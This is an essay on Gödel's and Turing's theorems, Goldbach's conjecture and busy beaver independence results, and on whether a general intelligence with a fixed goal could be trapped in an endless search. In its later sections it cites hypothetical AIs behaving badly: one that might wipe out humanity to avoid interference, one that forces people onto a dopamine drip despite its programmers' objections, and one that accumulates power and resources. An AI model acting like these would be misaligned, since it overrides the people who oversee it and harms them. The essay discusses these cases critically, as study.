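# Can a general intelligence keep a fixed goal when some questions cannot be settled?

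## Truth, proof and programs that never stop

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements with neither a proof nor a disproof. Five years later Alan Turing proved that no computer program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop. Some writers have since argued from these theorems that an AI with an unchanging goal could get stuck forever on a question such as Goldbach's conjecture, so a truly general intelligence must be able to drop its goals. How much of that follows depends on exactly what Gödel and Turing proved, and on a few distinctions that popular accounts tend to blur.

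The claim concerns agents, which are systems that choose among actions based on what they have observed. An agent's utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent ranks higher. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability given the action: EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o), summed over all outcomes o. In the standard theory, a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

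### Goldbach's conjecture

A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself, such as 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 8 is 3 + 5, and 100 is both 3 + 97 and 47 + 53. Christian Goldbach proposed a version of it in a letter to Leonhard Euler on 7 June 1742. MathWorld's *Goldbach Conjecture* gives his version as the claim that every number greater than 2 seems to be the sum of three primes (Goldbach counted 1 as a prime). Euler replied that this would follow from the simpler claim about even numbers, which he thought certain but could not prove.

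Nobody has since proved the conjecture. *GoldbachGPU* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) traces the verified range from 10,000 in the nineteenth century to 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. Tomás Oliveira e Silva, Siegfried Herzog and Silvio Pardi reached that limit with a distributed computation, published in 2014. Their record is still the benchmark, according to *A Lock-Free, Fully GPU-Resident Architecture for the Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture* (2026). Llorente-Saguer's program checks every even number up to 10<sup>12</sup> on a single consumer graphics card. No exception has been found, but there are infinitely many even numbers, so checking them one by one cannot prove the conjecture.

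As of November 2026, the conjecture has been neither proved nor disproved, according to a post updated that month on the blog Explaining Science (2019). Claimed proofs appear regularly. Qazaqzeh and Rawashdeh (2026) offered another that same month in *An Elementary Proof of the Binary Goldbach Conjecture*, while acknowledging that the problem is officially open and that many unverified proofs are in circulation. Their proof does not appear to work either. Their main theorem concerns how fast the number of prime pairs grows in the long run, so even a correct proof of it would leave an unspecified finite range of even numbers uncovered. They also use induction from one number to the next to prove a statement about a limit. Changing finitely many values cannot affect a limit, so there is no property of one number for the inductive step to extend to the next.

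### Formal systems and Gödel's theorems

Whether a statement has a proof depends on what counts as a proof. Logicians define this with a formal system, which consists of a precise language, starting statements called axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. The essay *Strange Loops* borrows a toy example from Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The only symbols are M, I and U, and the only axiom is the string MI. One rule allows adding a U to the end of any string that ends in I. Another allows doubling whatever follows the M. So MI yields MII, which yields MIIII, which yields MIIIIU. Each string in that chain is a theorem, and the chain up to it is its proof, which someone could check without knowing what the strings mean.

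The systems mathematicians use work the same way, with richer languages. Peano arithmetic has axioms for zero, for stepping from each number to the next, for addition and multiplication, and for proof by induction. ZFC, the standard set theory, is far stronger, and mathematicians can write nearly all of ordinary mathematics in it. A system proves a statement if some derivation ends in that statement, and refutes it if some derivation ends in its negation. A system is consistent if it never does both to the same statement. Here, a system is sound if everything it proves about whole numbers is true. Soundness is stronger than consistency, since a consistent system can still prove falsehoods.

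Because proof-checking is mechanical, a program can go through every string of symbols in order of length and print the conclusion of each one that is a valid proof. It eventually prints every theorem of the system, but it gives no signal that a statement still missing from the list will never appear.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem states that if a formal system is consistent, has axioms that a program can list, and contains a modest amount of arithmetic, then there is a statement in its language that the system neither proves nor refutes. (Gödel's own version assumed slightly more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936.) Logicians call such a statement independent of the system, or unprovable in it, where "unprovable" means neither provable nor refutable.

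In his proof, Gödel gave every formula and every derivation its own number, so that "this derivation proves that formula" became a statement about numbers, like "this number divides that one". Peano arithmetic can express such statements. Gödel then constructed a sentence G which, under this numbering, states that no number encodes a proof of G in Peano arithmetic. If Peano arithmetic proved G, then G would be false, and the system would have proved a falsehood. So if the system is sound, G has no proof in it, and since that is what G states, G is true. A sound system cannot refute a true sentence either, so G is independent of Peano arithmetic.

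Adding G to the axioms does not solve the problem, because the enlarged system has a new unprovable sentence of its own. Unprovability is always relative to a set of axioms. G has no proof in Peano arithmetic, but it has a one-line proof in Peano arithmetic plus G.

The second incompleteness theorem states that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. Using the code, Peano arithmetic can express its own consistency as "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1". The argument that G has no proof if Peano arithmetic is consistent is elementary enough to carry out inside Peano arithmetic. If Peano arithmetic also proved its own consistency, it would prove that G has no proof, which is equivalent to proving G. But if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it does not prove G, so it cannot prove its own consistency.

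### The halting problem

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. A short program can test the even numbers in turn, trying every way of splitting each one into two primes, and stop only if it reaches a number that has no such split. This program stops if the conjecture is false and runs for ever if it is true, so a general method for predicting whether programs stop would settle the conjecture.

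Turing showed in 1936 that there is no such method. The halting problem asks, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input. Suppose a program H always answered correctly. Then a programmer could use H to build another program, D, which takes the text of a program p as its input and does the following:

- D runs H to find out whether p stops when its input is its own text.
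- If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop.
- If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops at once.

If D stops when run on its own text, H must have output "runs for ever", which is wrong. If D never stops, H must have output "stops", which is also wrong. H therefore fails on at least one input, so no program is always right. The theorem still allows programs that are right about many cases and give no answer on the rest.

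Gödel's result, or something very close to it, follows from Turing's. Suppose a sound system settled every statement of the form "program p never stops on input x". Then a program could list the system's theorems until it reached either the statement or its negation, and report which it had found. That would solve the halting problem. So every sound system leaves some of these statements unsettled. The programs in the unsettled statements all run for ever, because if a program stops, a record of its run is enough to prove it.

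### Unprovable and undecidable

The two theorems are closely related, which is probably why people often mix up their terms. In *Re: Immortality*, a message to an internet mailing list, Clark (2000), for example, describes the Goldbach program and then supposes that the conjecture might be "Turing undecidable", in which case nobody would ever learn whether it was true, or even that it was undecidable.

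An undecidable problem, in Turing's sense, is an infinite family of yes-or-no questions that no single program answers correctly in every case. A single question cannot be undecidable in this sense. For example, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" correctly answers the question "Is Goldbach's conjecture true?" Nobody knows which, but decidability requires only that a correct program exist. The halting problem can be undecidable because it contains a question for every program and every input, and a finite program cannot hold an endless table of answers.

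Clark presumably meant unprovability, which does apply to a single statement, though always relative to a particular system. The difference matters for any argument about machines, because the undecidability of the halting problem rules out a program that can determine, for every program, whether it halts. It does not show that any particular question is unanswerable, including Goldbach's conjecture.

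Truth is a separate matter from proof. In an earlier exchange, *Godel, Turing and Truth*, Clark (1997) argued with a correspondent who held that Goldbach's conjecture is true or false only relative to a chosen system. Clark imagined his computer searching for a counterexample while attached to a hydrogen bomb that would explode if it ever found one. Whether the bomb explodes does not depend on anyone's axioms. Philosophers dispute whether every statement about infinite sets has a definite truth value, but it is hard to extend that doubt to whether a particular computation ever stops.

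### If no proof can settle it, it is true

Goldbach's conjecture claims that every number passes a mechanical check, so one failure would refute it. Logicians call claims of this form Π<sub>1</sub> statements, and we can call them Goldbach-type statements. Other examples are Gödel's sentence G ("no number codes a proof of G"), the claim that a given formal system is consistent, and the claim that a given program never stops.

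If a statement of this type can be neither proved nor refuted, it must be true. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is false. Then some even number is not the sum of two primes. There are only finitely many ways to split that number in two, and even a weak system of arithmetic can check them all in a formal derivation, so the system refutes the conjecture. Therefore, if the system does not refute the conjecture, the conjecture is true. The mathematician Peter Lynch set out this argument for newspaper readers in The Irish Times' *Goldbach's conjecture*.

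A mathematician who despaired of proving Goldbach's conjecture could not avoid the task by proving that it was independent and then concluding that it was true, because a proof of independence would also yield a proof of the conjecture. Let S be a consistent system that includes Peano arithmetic, and suppose S proved that the conjecture is independent of S. Then S would prove, in particular, that S does not refute the conjecture. S can also carry out the reasoning of the last paragraph, so it proves that if S does not refute the conjecture, the conjecture holds. S would therefore prove the conjecture, which means the conjecture would not be independent of S. S could also verify that this proof exists, so it would prove both that the conjecture has a proof in S and that it has none, which is impossible in a consistent system.

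A stronger system can do what S cannot. ZFC might one day prove that Peano arithmetic does not settle Goldbach's conjecture, but it would then also prove the conjecture, by the same two steps. Any proof that one system cannot settle a Goldbach-type question also gives the answer to that question. Clark's remark that nobody could ever find out is therefore right about a reasoner confined to one fixed system but wrong about mathematicians in general, who can adopt further axioms they find convincing.

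Independence results in set theory are usually conditional because of Gödel's second theorem. An inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that ZFC fails to prove something would also prove that ZFC is consistent, which ZFC cannot do if it is consistent. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that if ZFC is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. Their result leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but the same result about Goldbach's conjecture would show that the conjecture is true if ZFC is consistent, a condition few mathematicians would doubt.

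The twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2 (such as 11 and 13), does not behave like this. No single example could refute it. If it is false, there is a last pair, but knowing that a pair is the last requires knowing that there are no others among the infinitely many larger numbers. That is itself a Goldbach-type statement, and it could be true without having a proof. So the twin prime conjecture could be false even if ZFC cannot refute it, and learning that it was unprovable would not be enough to know whether it is true.

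### Known cases of unprovability

The standard example comes from the second incompleteness theorem. The consistency of Peano arithmetic is a Goldbach-type statement that Peano arithmetic, if sound, neither proves nor refutes. ZFC proves it, but does not prove its own consistency.

Researchers have made the example concrete for ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, using a Turing machine. This is Turing's idealised computer, a head that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape by following a finite table of states. The number of states roughly measures the program's length. A Turing machine can be written to work through all the proofs in ZFC and stop if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs for ever, but ZFC cannot prove that it does, because that would prove ZFC's own consistency.

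*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) presented the first reasonably small machine whose behaviour set theory cannot settle. The machine had 7,910 states, was a variation on the idea, and relied on a result by the logician Harvey Friedman that has no published proof. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists a machine of 748 states from the same month, and one of 432 states by Andrew J. Wade from August 2025. In October 2026 the record fell four times in eleven days, to 335 states, then 254, 230 and, on 21 October, 215. The last three machines come with files that a proof-checking program can verify. With two symbols on the tape, 215 states make a table of 430 entries, which would fit on a few sheets of paper.

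*Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (Stérin and Woods, 2021) defines the busy beaver number BB(n) as the largest number of steps taken by any n-state, two-symbol machine that eventually stops when started on a blank tape. Anyone who knew BB(n) could determine whether any n-state machine stops by running it for that many steps, because a machine still running after that will never stop. Researchers have proved the value of BB(5), and the 215-state machine shows that set theory cannot prove the value of BB(215). The smallest n for which set theory cannot prove the value may be much lower. BusyBeaverWiki reports Scott Aaronson's conjecture that it is at most 20.

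Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, which announced the 2016 machine, also describes a 4,888-state machine by Adam Yedidia that stops only if Goldbach's conjecture has a counterexample. By November 2024, a contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), a forum for users of the proof-checking language Lean, had reduced this to 25 states. Knowing BB(25) would therefore decide the conjecture in principle, though the number is far too large for anyone to run a machine that long. The fact that 25 is less than 215 is not evidence against independence, since 215 is only the smallest case anyone has found so far.

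Nobody knows whether Goldbach's conjecture is independent of ZFC or of any weaker system in common use. The machines above don't help answer this, because their designers built them to encode a statement already known to be unprovable, whereas Goldbach's conjecture arose from ordinary arithmetic. In the Irish Times article, Lynch finds no solid reason to suspect that the conjecture is unprovable, other than that nobody has proved it in nearly 280 years.

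A conjecture's age looks like weaker evidence that it is unprovable now than when he wrote. The Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of primes that dates from 1859, is also equivalent to a Goldbach-type statement, and it had also gone unproved. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that on 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released what he believed to be a proof, found with the company's model Claude and written in some 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified that the statement and the proof were correct. No known argument derives Goldbach's conjecture from the Riemann hypothesis. But for more than 160 years an observer could have wrongly concluded that the Riemann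 hypothesis was true but unprovable, on the same grounds that people offer for Goldbach's conjecture.

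## The argument that a fixed goal leads to an endless search

John K. Clark, who imagined wiring the Goldbach program to a hydrogen bomb, has argued since at least 2009 that a mind needs to be able to give up any of its goals. He worked out the mathematical half of the argument in the 1990s on the Extropians list, an internet mailing list about how technology might transform human life. His writing there was about what a mind can know rather than what it should want.

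### From limits on knowledge to limits on goals

In November 1996 members of the list discussed whether a being who ran our world as a computer simulation would understand everything that happened in it. Clark (1996), in *God*, replied that no finite being could. He argued that anyone can learn the rules of chess in a few minutes and then spend a lifetime on their consequences, and that Gödel's theorem applies to every finite mind. If Goldbach's conjecture were true but unprovable, he wrote, then a billion years from now our hyperintelligent descendants would still be looking for a proof and testing numbers for a counterexample, and would have found neither.

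A month later another member, James Rogers, suggested that computations go unfinished only because people are unwilling to wait. In reply, Clark (1996) pointed out in *Singularity Worship* that for some tasks, such as factoring a number, it is easy to work out in advance the longest the computer could take. For other tasks nobody can find any such limit, and the wait might never end.

Clark had imagined asking a computer program whether it would ever stop if it decided to look for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. Hal Finney, another member of the discussion, joked that of course the program would stop, because it would get bored after a few numbers. Clark (1997), in *The Meaning of Life*, dismissed this, writing that the search was only an example and that no general method can determine whether any given program will stop. In December 2000, he again described the same endless search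 for a proof and a counterexample.

By October 2009 Clark was drawing a conclusion about goals, in a dispute on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. This account of his position comes from an opponent, Robin Lee Powell, who had argued with him several times before and was not trying to be generous. Powell (2009), in *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here*, quotes one sentence of Clark's and describes him as worried about a mind that keeps trying the same thing for ever. Powell also says Clark believed that a mind without fixed goals would be immune to the halting problem.

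Clark (2024) gave his own account in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a letter to the journal *Science* that he also posted online. He wrote that no intelligence, human or machine, could stay sane with a top goal it could never alter, because the goal might turn out to be impossible or ridiculous, or might put the mind into an infinite loop. He thought this was why evolution had produced boredom and why Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics would never work. In Asimov's stories, these built-in rules require a robot to protect humans, obey them and preserve itself, in that order of priority. Clark added that humans have no unalterable top goal, not even self-preservation.

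Clark discussed the Goldbach program in a separate paragraph of the same letter. He argued that if nobody can predict whether such a simple program will stop, nobody can predict how a superintelligent computer will treat us. He did not say there that an unalterable goal would trap a mind in the Goldbach search.

### The premises

The full argument is therefore a reconstruction. It combines the mathematics of the 1996 messages with the letter's claim about goals and with Powell's description of what Clark believed in 2009:

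1. Anyone can ask a general intelligence anything.
2. Some true statements have no proof, and no method picks them all out.
3. A mind with a fixed top goal pursues that goal until it has achieved it.
4. So some request would hold such a mind for ever.
5. Only a mind that can drop its goals escapes, so a general intelligence cannot have a fixed top goal.

There is a gap between being asked a question and having a goal of answering it. A machine whose top goal is to make steel can reply "I don't know" to a question about primes and go back to making steel. The argument has more force if the machine's top goal is obedience and someone orders it to settle Goldbach's conjecture, where settling means producing either a proof or a counterexample. "I don't know" is then a failure to obey. (Asimov's robots would have a partial escape, since protecting people comes before obedience and a robot would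 have to break off its search to pull someone out of a river. An agent with obedience alone at the top has no such exception.)

The premise about unprovable truths also needs qualifying, because a statement is unprovable only relative to a system, and an agent that cannot settle it with one set of axioms might adopt stronger ones. This would help with some statements but not all. If the agent is a program and takes no advice from outside, its rule for adopting new axioms is part of the program, so another program could list every axiom the agent would ever adopt. If that whole collection is consistent, Gödel's theorem applies to it, and the agent would still be unable to settle some statements.

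Clark was also right that no method picks out all the unprovable truths. Suppose an agent had a warning program that never gave a false alarm and eventually flagged every Goldbach-type statement that was true but unprovable in the agent's system. To find out whether some program p ever stops, the agent could alternate between running p for one more step, checking one more candidate for a proof that p never stops, and running the warning program for one more step on the statement "p never stops". If p stops, the agent will see it stop. Otherwise, the agent will eventually find a proof or get a warning, and either one means that p never stops. This procedure would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so any warning program that never gives a false alarm must miss some unprovable truths.

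In 1996, however, Clark went further. He wrote that we could at least turn to other work if we could prove that a conjecture was "either untrue or un-provable", and that Turing had shown even this to be impossible. Turing showed only that no single method works for every statement. Gödel's sentence G is an exception to Clark's claim. Because G states its own unprovability in Peano arithmetic, it is either untrue or unprovable there, and this can be proved within Peano arithmetic itself. An agent that trusted Peano arithmetic and was told to find a proof of G in it could work out that no such proof exists.

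The argument therefore succeeds only if the order concerns a statement that is unprovable and that the agent cannot recognise as unprovable. Nobody knows whether Goldbach's conjecture is such a statement. If ZFC is consistent, the agent would certainly search forever if it were told to run the 215-state Turing machine until it stops or to find a proof in ZFC that it never will. But the published description of the machine explains why the task is hopeless, and the agent could read it. The theorems guarantee that any agent of this kind will fail to recognise some hopeless orders, but anyone who had identified one could tell the agent that it is hopeless.

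### The search, step by step

Suppose the agent accepts the order and works in a fixed, sound system S, such as Peano arithmetic. Testing every even number would never end, so the agent alternates between testing numbers and looking for proofs. In each round it checks whether the next even number is the sum of two primes. Then it checks whether the next string of symbols, in order of length, is a valid proof of Goldbach's conjecture in S. In round 1 it finds that 4 is 2 + 2 and rejects the first string. In round 49 it reaches 100, finds 3 + 97, and rejects the forty-ninth string.

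What happens in the end depends on the conjecture and on S:

- If the conjecture is false, the search ends in the round that reaches the smallest counterexample.
- If the conjecture is true and S proves it, the search ends in the round that reaches the shortest proof.
- If the conjecture is true and S does not prove it, the search never ends.

The agent doesn't also need to look for a formal refutation of Goldbach's conjecture, because if the conjecture is false, testing numbers will eventually find a counterexample. The search is therefore endless exactly when the conjecture is true and unprovable in S.

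The agent cannot tell from its own progress which case it is in. After a million rounds it has tested every even number up to 2,000,002 and rejected a million strings. This could happen whether a proof turns up in the next round or no proof exists.

Gödel's theorem makes this search endless in some cases, but the search can also take too long for any real machine when a proof exists. If the language of S has 50 symbols, there are about 10<sup>1699</sup> strings of 1,000 symbols. The search could need that many rounds to reach a proof of that length, which would fill less than a page, and no physical computer could get that far. An agent that could never leave an unfinished search of this kind would get stuck on most ordinary theorems, including many that undergraduates prove for homework.

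Clark considered one shortcut, which is to add Goldbach's conjecture to the axioms. The agent would then have a one-line proof. If the conjecture is true and S already proves it, the new axiom is unnecessary. If it is true but unprovable in S, the axiom is an improvement. But if it is false, the enlarged system is inconsistent, because S already refutes the conjecture. Clark thought the risk too great because nobody would know which case they were in. Assuming the conjecture also may not count as obeying an order to settle it, since most people who gave that order would feel cheated.

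### The reply from finite memory

Turing's theorem is about machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. On SL4, Powell argued that this makes the theorem irrelevant to real minds. He summarised a paper containing a theorem that, on a realistic computer, an observer can in principle detect any computation that will never halt. A state is a complete description of the machine at one moment, including the contents of its memory and its position in the program. A machine with finite memory has a finite number of possible states, N. If it has not stopped after N steps, it must have been in some state twice. Its next step depends only on its current state, so it will repeat the same loop for ever. An observer can therefore find out whether the machine will ever halt by running it for N steps. This works only if the machine receives no outside input while it runs and nothing in it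 is random.

This is correct, and it answers Clark's remark, which Powell quotes, that if there are limits even with infinite memory, there must certainly be limits with finite memory. A finite machine is no more powerful than an unlimited one, but its behavior is easier to predict. For machines with a fixed amount of memory, a single method always predicts correctly, although the observer needs a larger machine to carry it out.

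Powell gave the number of possible memory states as the square of the number of bits, an error that hides how little practical use the method has. Each bit can be 0 or 1, so b bits have 2<sup>b</sup> possible states. A memory of 1,024 bytes, far smaller than that of a cheap digital watch, has 8,192 bits. Powell's formula gives about 67 million states, which a laptop could step through in less than a second. The correct number is 2<sup>8192</sup>, or about 10<sup>2466</sup>. A computer that took 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second for the entire age of the universe would complete only about 4 × 10<sup>35</sup> steps.

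The same reply had appeared on the Extropians list nine years earlier, with the right exponent. Dan Fabulich, answering Clark, pointed out that a Pentium II computer with 512 megabytes of memory could not hold a number greater than 2 to the power of its number of bits, so it could test only finitely many even numbers. He suggested that a computer with 1,024 megabytes could work out whether it would halt. Doubling the memory is about right, because the larger computer can count steps until the count passes the number of possible states, and that counter needs only about as many bits as the smaller machine has. Recording every state would take an absurd amount of storage. The main obstacle is the time this would take. Fabulich also saw that predicting the 1,024-megabyte machine would require a larger one, and so on indefinitely. An agent could not rely on this method to check all of its own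 possible computations, because the observer always has to be bigger than what it observes.

Powell knew that the paper treated its result as purely theoretical, but he disagreed. He suggested that a machine mind could break its code into small functions and test each one, and he estimated that a function using a few megabytes of memory would have few enough states to record on an ordinary hard drive. That estimate is wrong, because even one megabyte has more than 10<sup>2,000,000</sup> possible states. His proposal makes more sense if the mind tests every possible input to a function rather than every state. A function that takes four bytes of input has only about 4 billion possible inputs, and a computer could try them all if each run is short.

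But this kind of testing would not catch the Goldbach search. The function that tries to split one even number into two primes always finishes, and so does the function that checks whether one string is a proof, so both would pass. The search can still run forever, because its outer loop moves on to the next number and the next string whenever it finds neither a counterexample nor a proof.

Watching for a repeated state would not help the agent notice that it was stuck either. The number under test gets larger in every round, so the machine doesn't return to an earlier state until it runs out of memory. Then, depending on how it was programmed, it may stop with an error message, or the number may roll over to zero and the search start again, which is a real loop. An observer could then correctly report that the machine will never find a counterexample. But this would only mean that no counterexample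 is small enough to fit in that machine's memory, and Goldbach's conjecture is about all even numbers, including those too large for any computer to store. The shortest proof might not fit in the memory either. Finite memory therefore makes the machine's behaviour predictable in principle, but it doesn't make the agent's order any easier to carry out.

### Having a goal and working on it

An agent that ran out of memory during the search would have to do something else. If it still wanted to settle the conjecture, it might pause the search to order more memory or persuade someone to install it. In October 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote on the Extropians list that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had said an AI ordered to solve Goldbach's conjecture might wipe out humanity to stop us from interfering. Yudkowsky thought this worry was rather elementary. Minsky's AI has the same order as Clark's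 and is just as fixed on it, but it makes plans, anticipates obstacles and does many things besides testing numbers and checking proofs, so it isn't stuck in a loop.

Minsky assumed that an AI pursuing a goal until it is achieved would go on wanting the answer and do whatever seemed likely to help, whereas Clark's argument depends on the AI spending every step on the search itself. Neither Gödel's theorem nor Turing's implies that it must. Ordinary computers run programs that are never meant to finish, such as the one that checks for keystrokes, while doing other work by giving each program a share of the processor's time.

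Even obedience does not require the agent to spend all its effort on a single search. Suppose someone orders it to settle Goldbach's conjecture and, an hour later, orders it to make tea. It can make the tea and then return to the conjecture. It fails to do so only if its designers also required it to finish each order before starting the next, and they could change that scheduling rule while leaving obedience as its top goal. An obedient agent would also stop working on the conjecture if ordered to.

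In December 1996 Clark wrote that waiting for an answer might be futile but that we could never know this, "so we end up running the program forever". That does not follow, because someone who cannot tell whether a search will ever succeed may still have good reasons to stop or pause it. The conclusion follows only if having a goal means never suspending work on it, and the whole argument against fixed goals depends on that premise.

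## What stays fixed in a fixed goal, and whether boredom changes it

A mathematician who gives up on Goldbach's conjecture after six months may still hope, for the rest of her life, that somebody proves it. She has stopped working on the goal but hasn't stopped wanting it. Arguments about fixed goals often confuse the two, partly because "fixed" can describe different parts of an agent:

- its program, if nobody (including the agent) ever changes the code
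- its ranking of outcomes, if its utility function always gives the same outcomes the same scores
- its list of current tasks, if every task stays on the list until the agent has finished it

Any of these can change while another stays the same. A program could pick a new goal at random every midnight and store it in memory. Its code would never change, but its ranking of outcomes would change every day. An engineer could replace an agent's slow test for primes with a faster one, which would change its code but not its ranking of outcomes.

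The list of tasks can also change while the ranking stays fixed. Suppose an agent gives a score of 100 to settling Goldbach's conjecture and 10 to settling an easier problem, and each month has time to work on only one of them. At first it puts its probability of success that month at 20 per cent for Goldbach and 50 per cent for the easier problem, so Goldbach has the higher expected utility, 20 against 5. After years of failure, it puts the probability for Goldbach at only 2 per cent, which lowers the expected utility to 2. The agent switches to the easier problem, although neither score has changed.

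### Fixed tasks and fixed rankings

Clark's argument depends on a fixed list of tasks. The Goldbach search traps an agent only if nothing can remove the search from the list, or move it down the list, before it ends. People who expect an AI to keep its goals, however, usually mean that it will keep its ranking of outcomes.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends a version of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. In the simplest case he considers, designers write a utility function into an AI's program. The AI plans, analyses data and calculates expected results in the same way whatever the function is, so the designers could replace it with any other.

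The same idea appears in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a debate on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI. The opening post describes an AI whose goal is to make humans happy and which decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. When people protest, the AI understands and believes them, and realises that its programmers now regard the goal as a mistake. It carries on because doing what the programmers want was never part of its goal. This AI is frightening, but it isn't stuck in a loop. Its ranking stays fixed while it constantly revises its beliefs, and it would change its plans if it found a better drug.

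Clark also complained in the letter to *Science* that an unalterable top goal might turn out to be ridiculous. That complaint applies to a fixed ranking, and the dopamine drip is a good example. But the danger comes from giving the AI the wrong goal. It doesn't depend on Gödel's or Turing's results, and it would be just as serious if every mathematical truth had a one-page proof.

### Kinds of goal

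Agents adopt subgoals as means to other goals, and drop them when they stop being useful. Armstrong gives the example of an AI that accumulates power and resources but would stop if it found a better way to achieve its final goal. Similarly, an agent that works on Goldbach's conjecture only to win a prize will abandon the conjecture if the prize committee disbands, without changing its final goal. Many goals that people drop in everyday life are subgoals like this, so dropping them is poor evidence that people change their final goals.

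Richard Loosemore, whose paper *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* had started the LessWrong debate, called the distinction between final goals and subgoals "pretty artificial". If friendliness to humans is dangerous as a final goal, he suggested, designers could make it a subgoal under a longer final goal, which would be vague and generous and include a warning against going to extremes. The AI would still have a final goal, but a different one. Loosemore preferred to give no goal special status and to subject them all to a large number of constraints. That is a more serious alternative, but it doesn't require the AI's priorities to change over time, because a large set of goals and constraints can be as fixed as a single goal.

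Goals also differ in whether they require reaching a state or maximizing a quantity. An agent whose goal is to settle Goldbach's conjecture is finished once it does so. An agent whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible never finishes, but every new digit counts as a success. The Goldbach search is worrying because it can go on forever and achieve nothing.

A goal of reaching a state can also turn into a goal of maximizing something. If an agent gives a score of 1 to outcomes in which it has settled the conjecture and 0 to all others, the expected utility of an action is the probability that the conjecture ends up settled. Even after finding a proof, the agent can raise that probability a little by checking the proof again, and then again on different hardware. A designer could prevent this by adding an instruction to stop once the probability passes some threshold. *A Little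 Puzzle about Termination*, another LessWrong post, points out that the agent only has to be certain enough to stop, and does not have to know that it is. This avoids an infinite regress in which the agent must be certain that it is certain enough, and certain of that too. A thermostat similarly turns the heating off when it reads 20 degrees, without a further check on that reading.

It also matters whether an agent weighs a goal against its other goals or ranks it above them all. An agent that weighs its goals can give up a small gain in one for a large gain in another, but if it ranks one goal above the rest, the others only break ties. An agent that ranked settling Goldbach's conjecture above everything else would rather raise its chance of doing so from 2 per cent to 2.0001 per cent than cure every known disease.

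This version of a fixed goal best fits Clark's fears. As long as more effort offered any additional chance of success, the agent would put everything into Goldbach's conjecture. It might not just repeat one search, and might also design faster computers or look for stronger axioms, but it would do useful things only to help settle the conjecture. The problem comes from giving one goal overriding priority, so an equally fixed ranking that weighed Goldbach against other goals would avoid it.

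A goal can also be impossible. Armstrong's example is to disprove, within classical logic, modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer B from A and "if A then B". He thinks an intelligent agent could have this goal and would soon see that it amounts to proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally attempted. If the agent became certain that it would fail, every action would have zero chance of success. The goal would then give it no reason to prefer searching to doing something else, so it would choose based on any other goals it had.

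Armstrong excludes some goals from the orthogonality thesis, such as an agent's goal of proving the Gödel sentence of the being it would be if it were more intelligent. He calls this goal mathematically incompatible with changes in intelligence. It refers to the agent's own abilities, so the sentence the agent has to prove changes whenever the agent improves. The exception is narrow, and it doesn't cover a goal like proving Goldbach's conjecture, which is the same statement for every agent, however intelligent.

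### The case for boredom

Clark thought that boredom evolved because minds need a way out of hopeless searches. The best argument for this is that no method can identify every hopeless search, so an agent that refused to stop until it had proved its search hopeless might never stop. A bored person stops without waiting for a proof.

Boredom will sometimes end a search that would have succeeded. An agent that got bored with every endless search, and with no others, would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. So if the agent is a program and its boredom ends every endless search, it must also end some searches that would have finished. Any other rule that ended every endless search would make the same kind of mistake, so this is not a reason to do without boredom.

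Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* makes the more ambitious claim that any intelligence can, by its nature, "jump out of the task" at hand and look back over its own work (p. 37). His example is a sleepy reader who puts a book aside unfinished and turns off the light. More than 400 pages later, he writes that a drive to jump out of the system lies behind all progress in art, music and other human endeavours.

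His toy system of M, I and U shows how useful this can be. Its four rules allow adding a U after a final I, doubling whatever follows the M, replacing III with U, and deleting UU. The puzzle is whether these rules can turn MI into MU. A program that applies them in every possible order will produce new strings forever without reaching MU.

A person who steps back from the rules can notice that the number of I's is never a multiple of 3. The starting string MI has one I. One rule can double the number of I's and another subtracts 3 from it, but neither can turn a number that isn't a multiple of 3 into one that is. The other two rules leave the number unchanged. MU has no I's, and zero is a multiple of 3, so the rules can never produce MU.

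This is better than boredom because the person learns that the search is hopeless. But it depends on finding a pattern, and no agent can count on finding one every time. Hofstadter's claim also doesn't require a change of goals. Someone who starts counting I's still wants to know whether the rules can produce MU, and counting gives them the answer. Similarly, a reader who stops because they are sleepy may still finish the book tomorrow.

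*AGI* (2024), a blog post that quotes both of Hofstadter's remarks, goes beyond them in arguing that a general intelligence must be able to jump in every direction, including into insanity. If that were true, it would undermine Clark's case for flexibility, since he wanted minds to be able to drop their goals to stay sane.

### A monitor, and whatever controls the monitor

In the 2009 argument on the SL4 mailing list, Powell argued that a mind with a fixed goal could still do whatever boredom would let it do. He wrote that a mind that kept repeating itself in a pointless infinite loop "isn't a 'fixed goal mind', it's a moron." He had suggested a separate thread, a second program that runs alongside the main one and watches it, and he argued that this program and boredom are both ways to notice a lack of progress and try something else.

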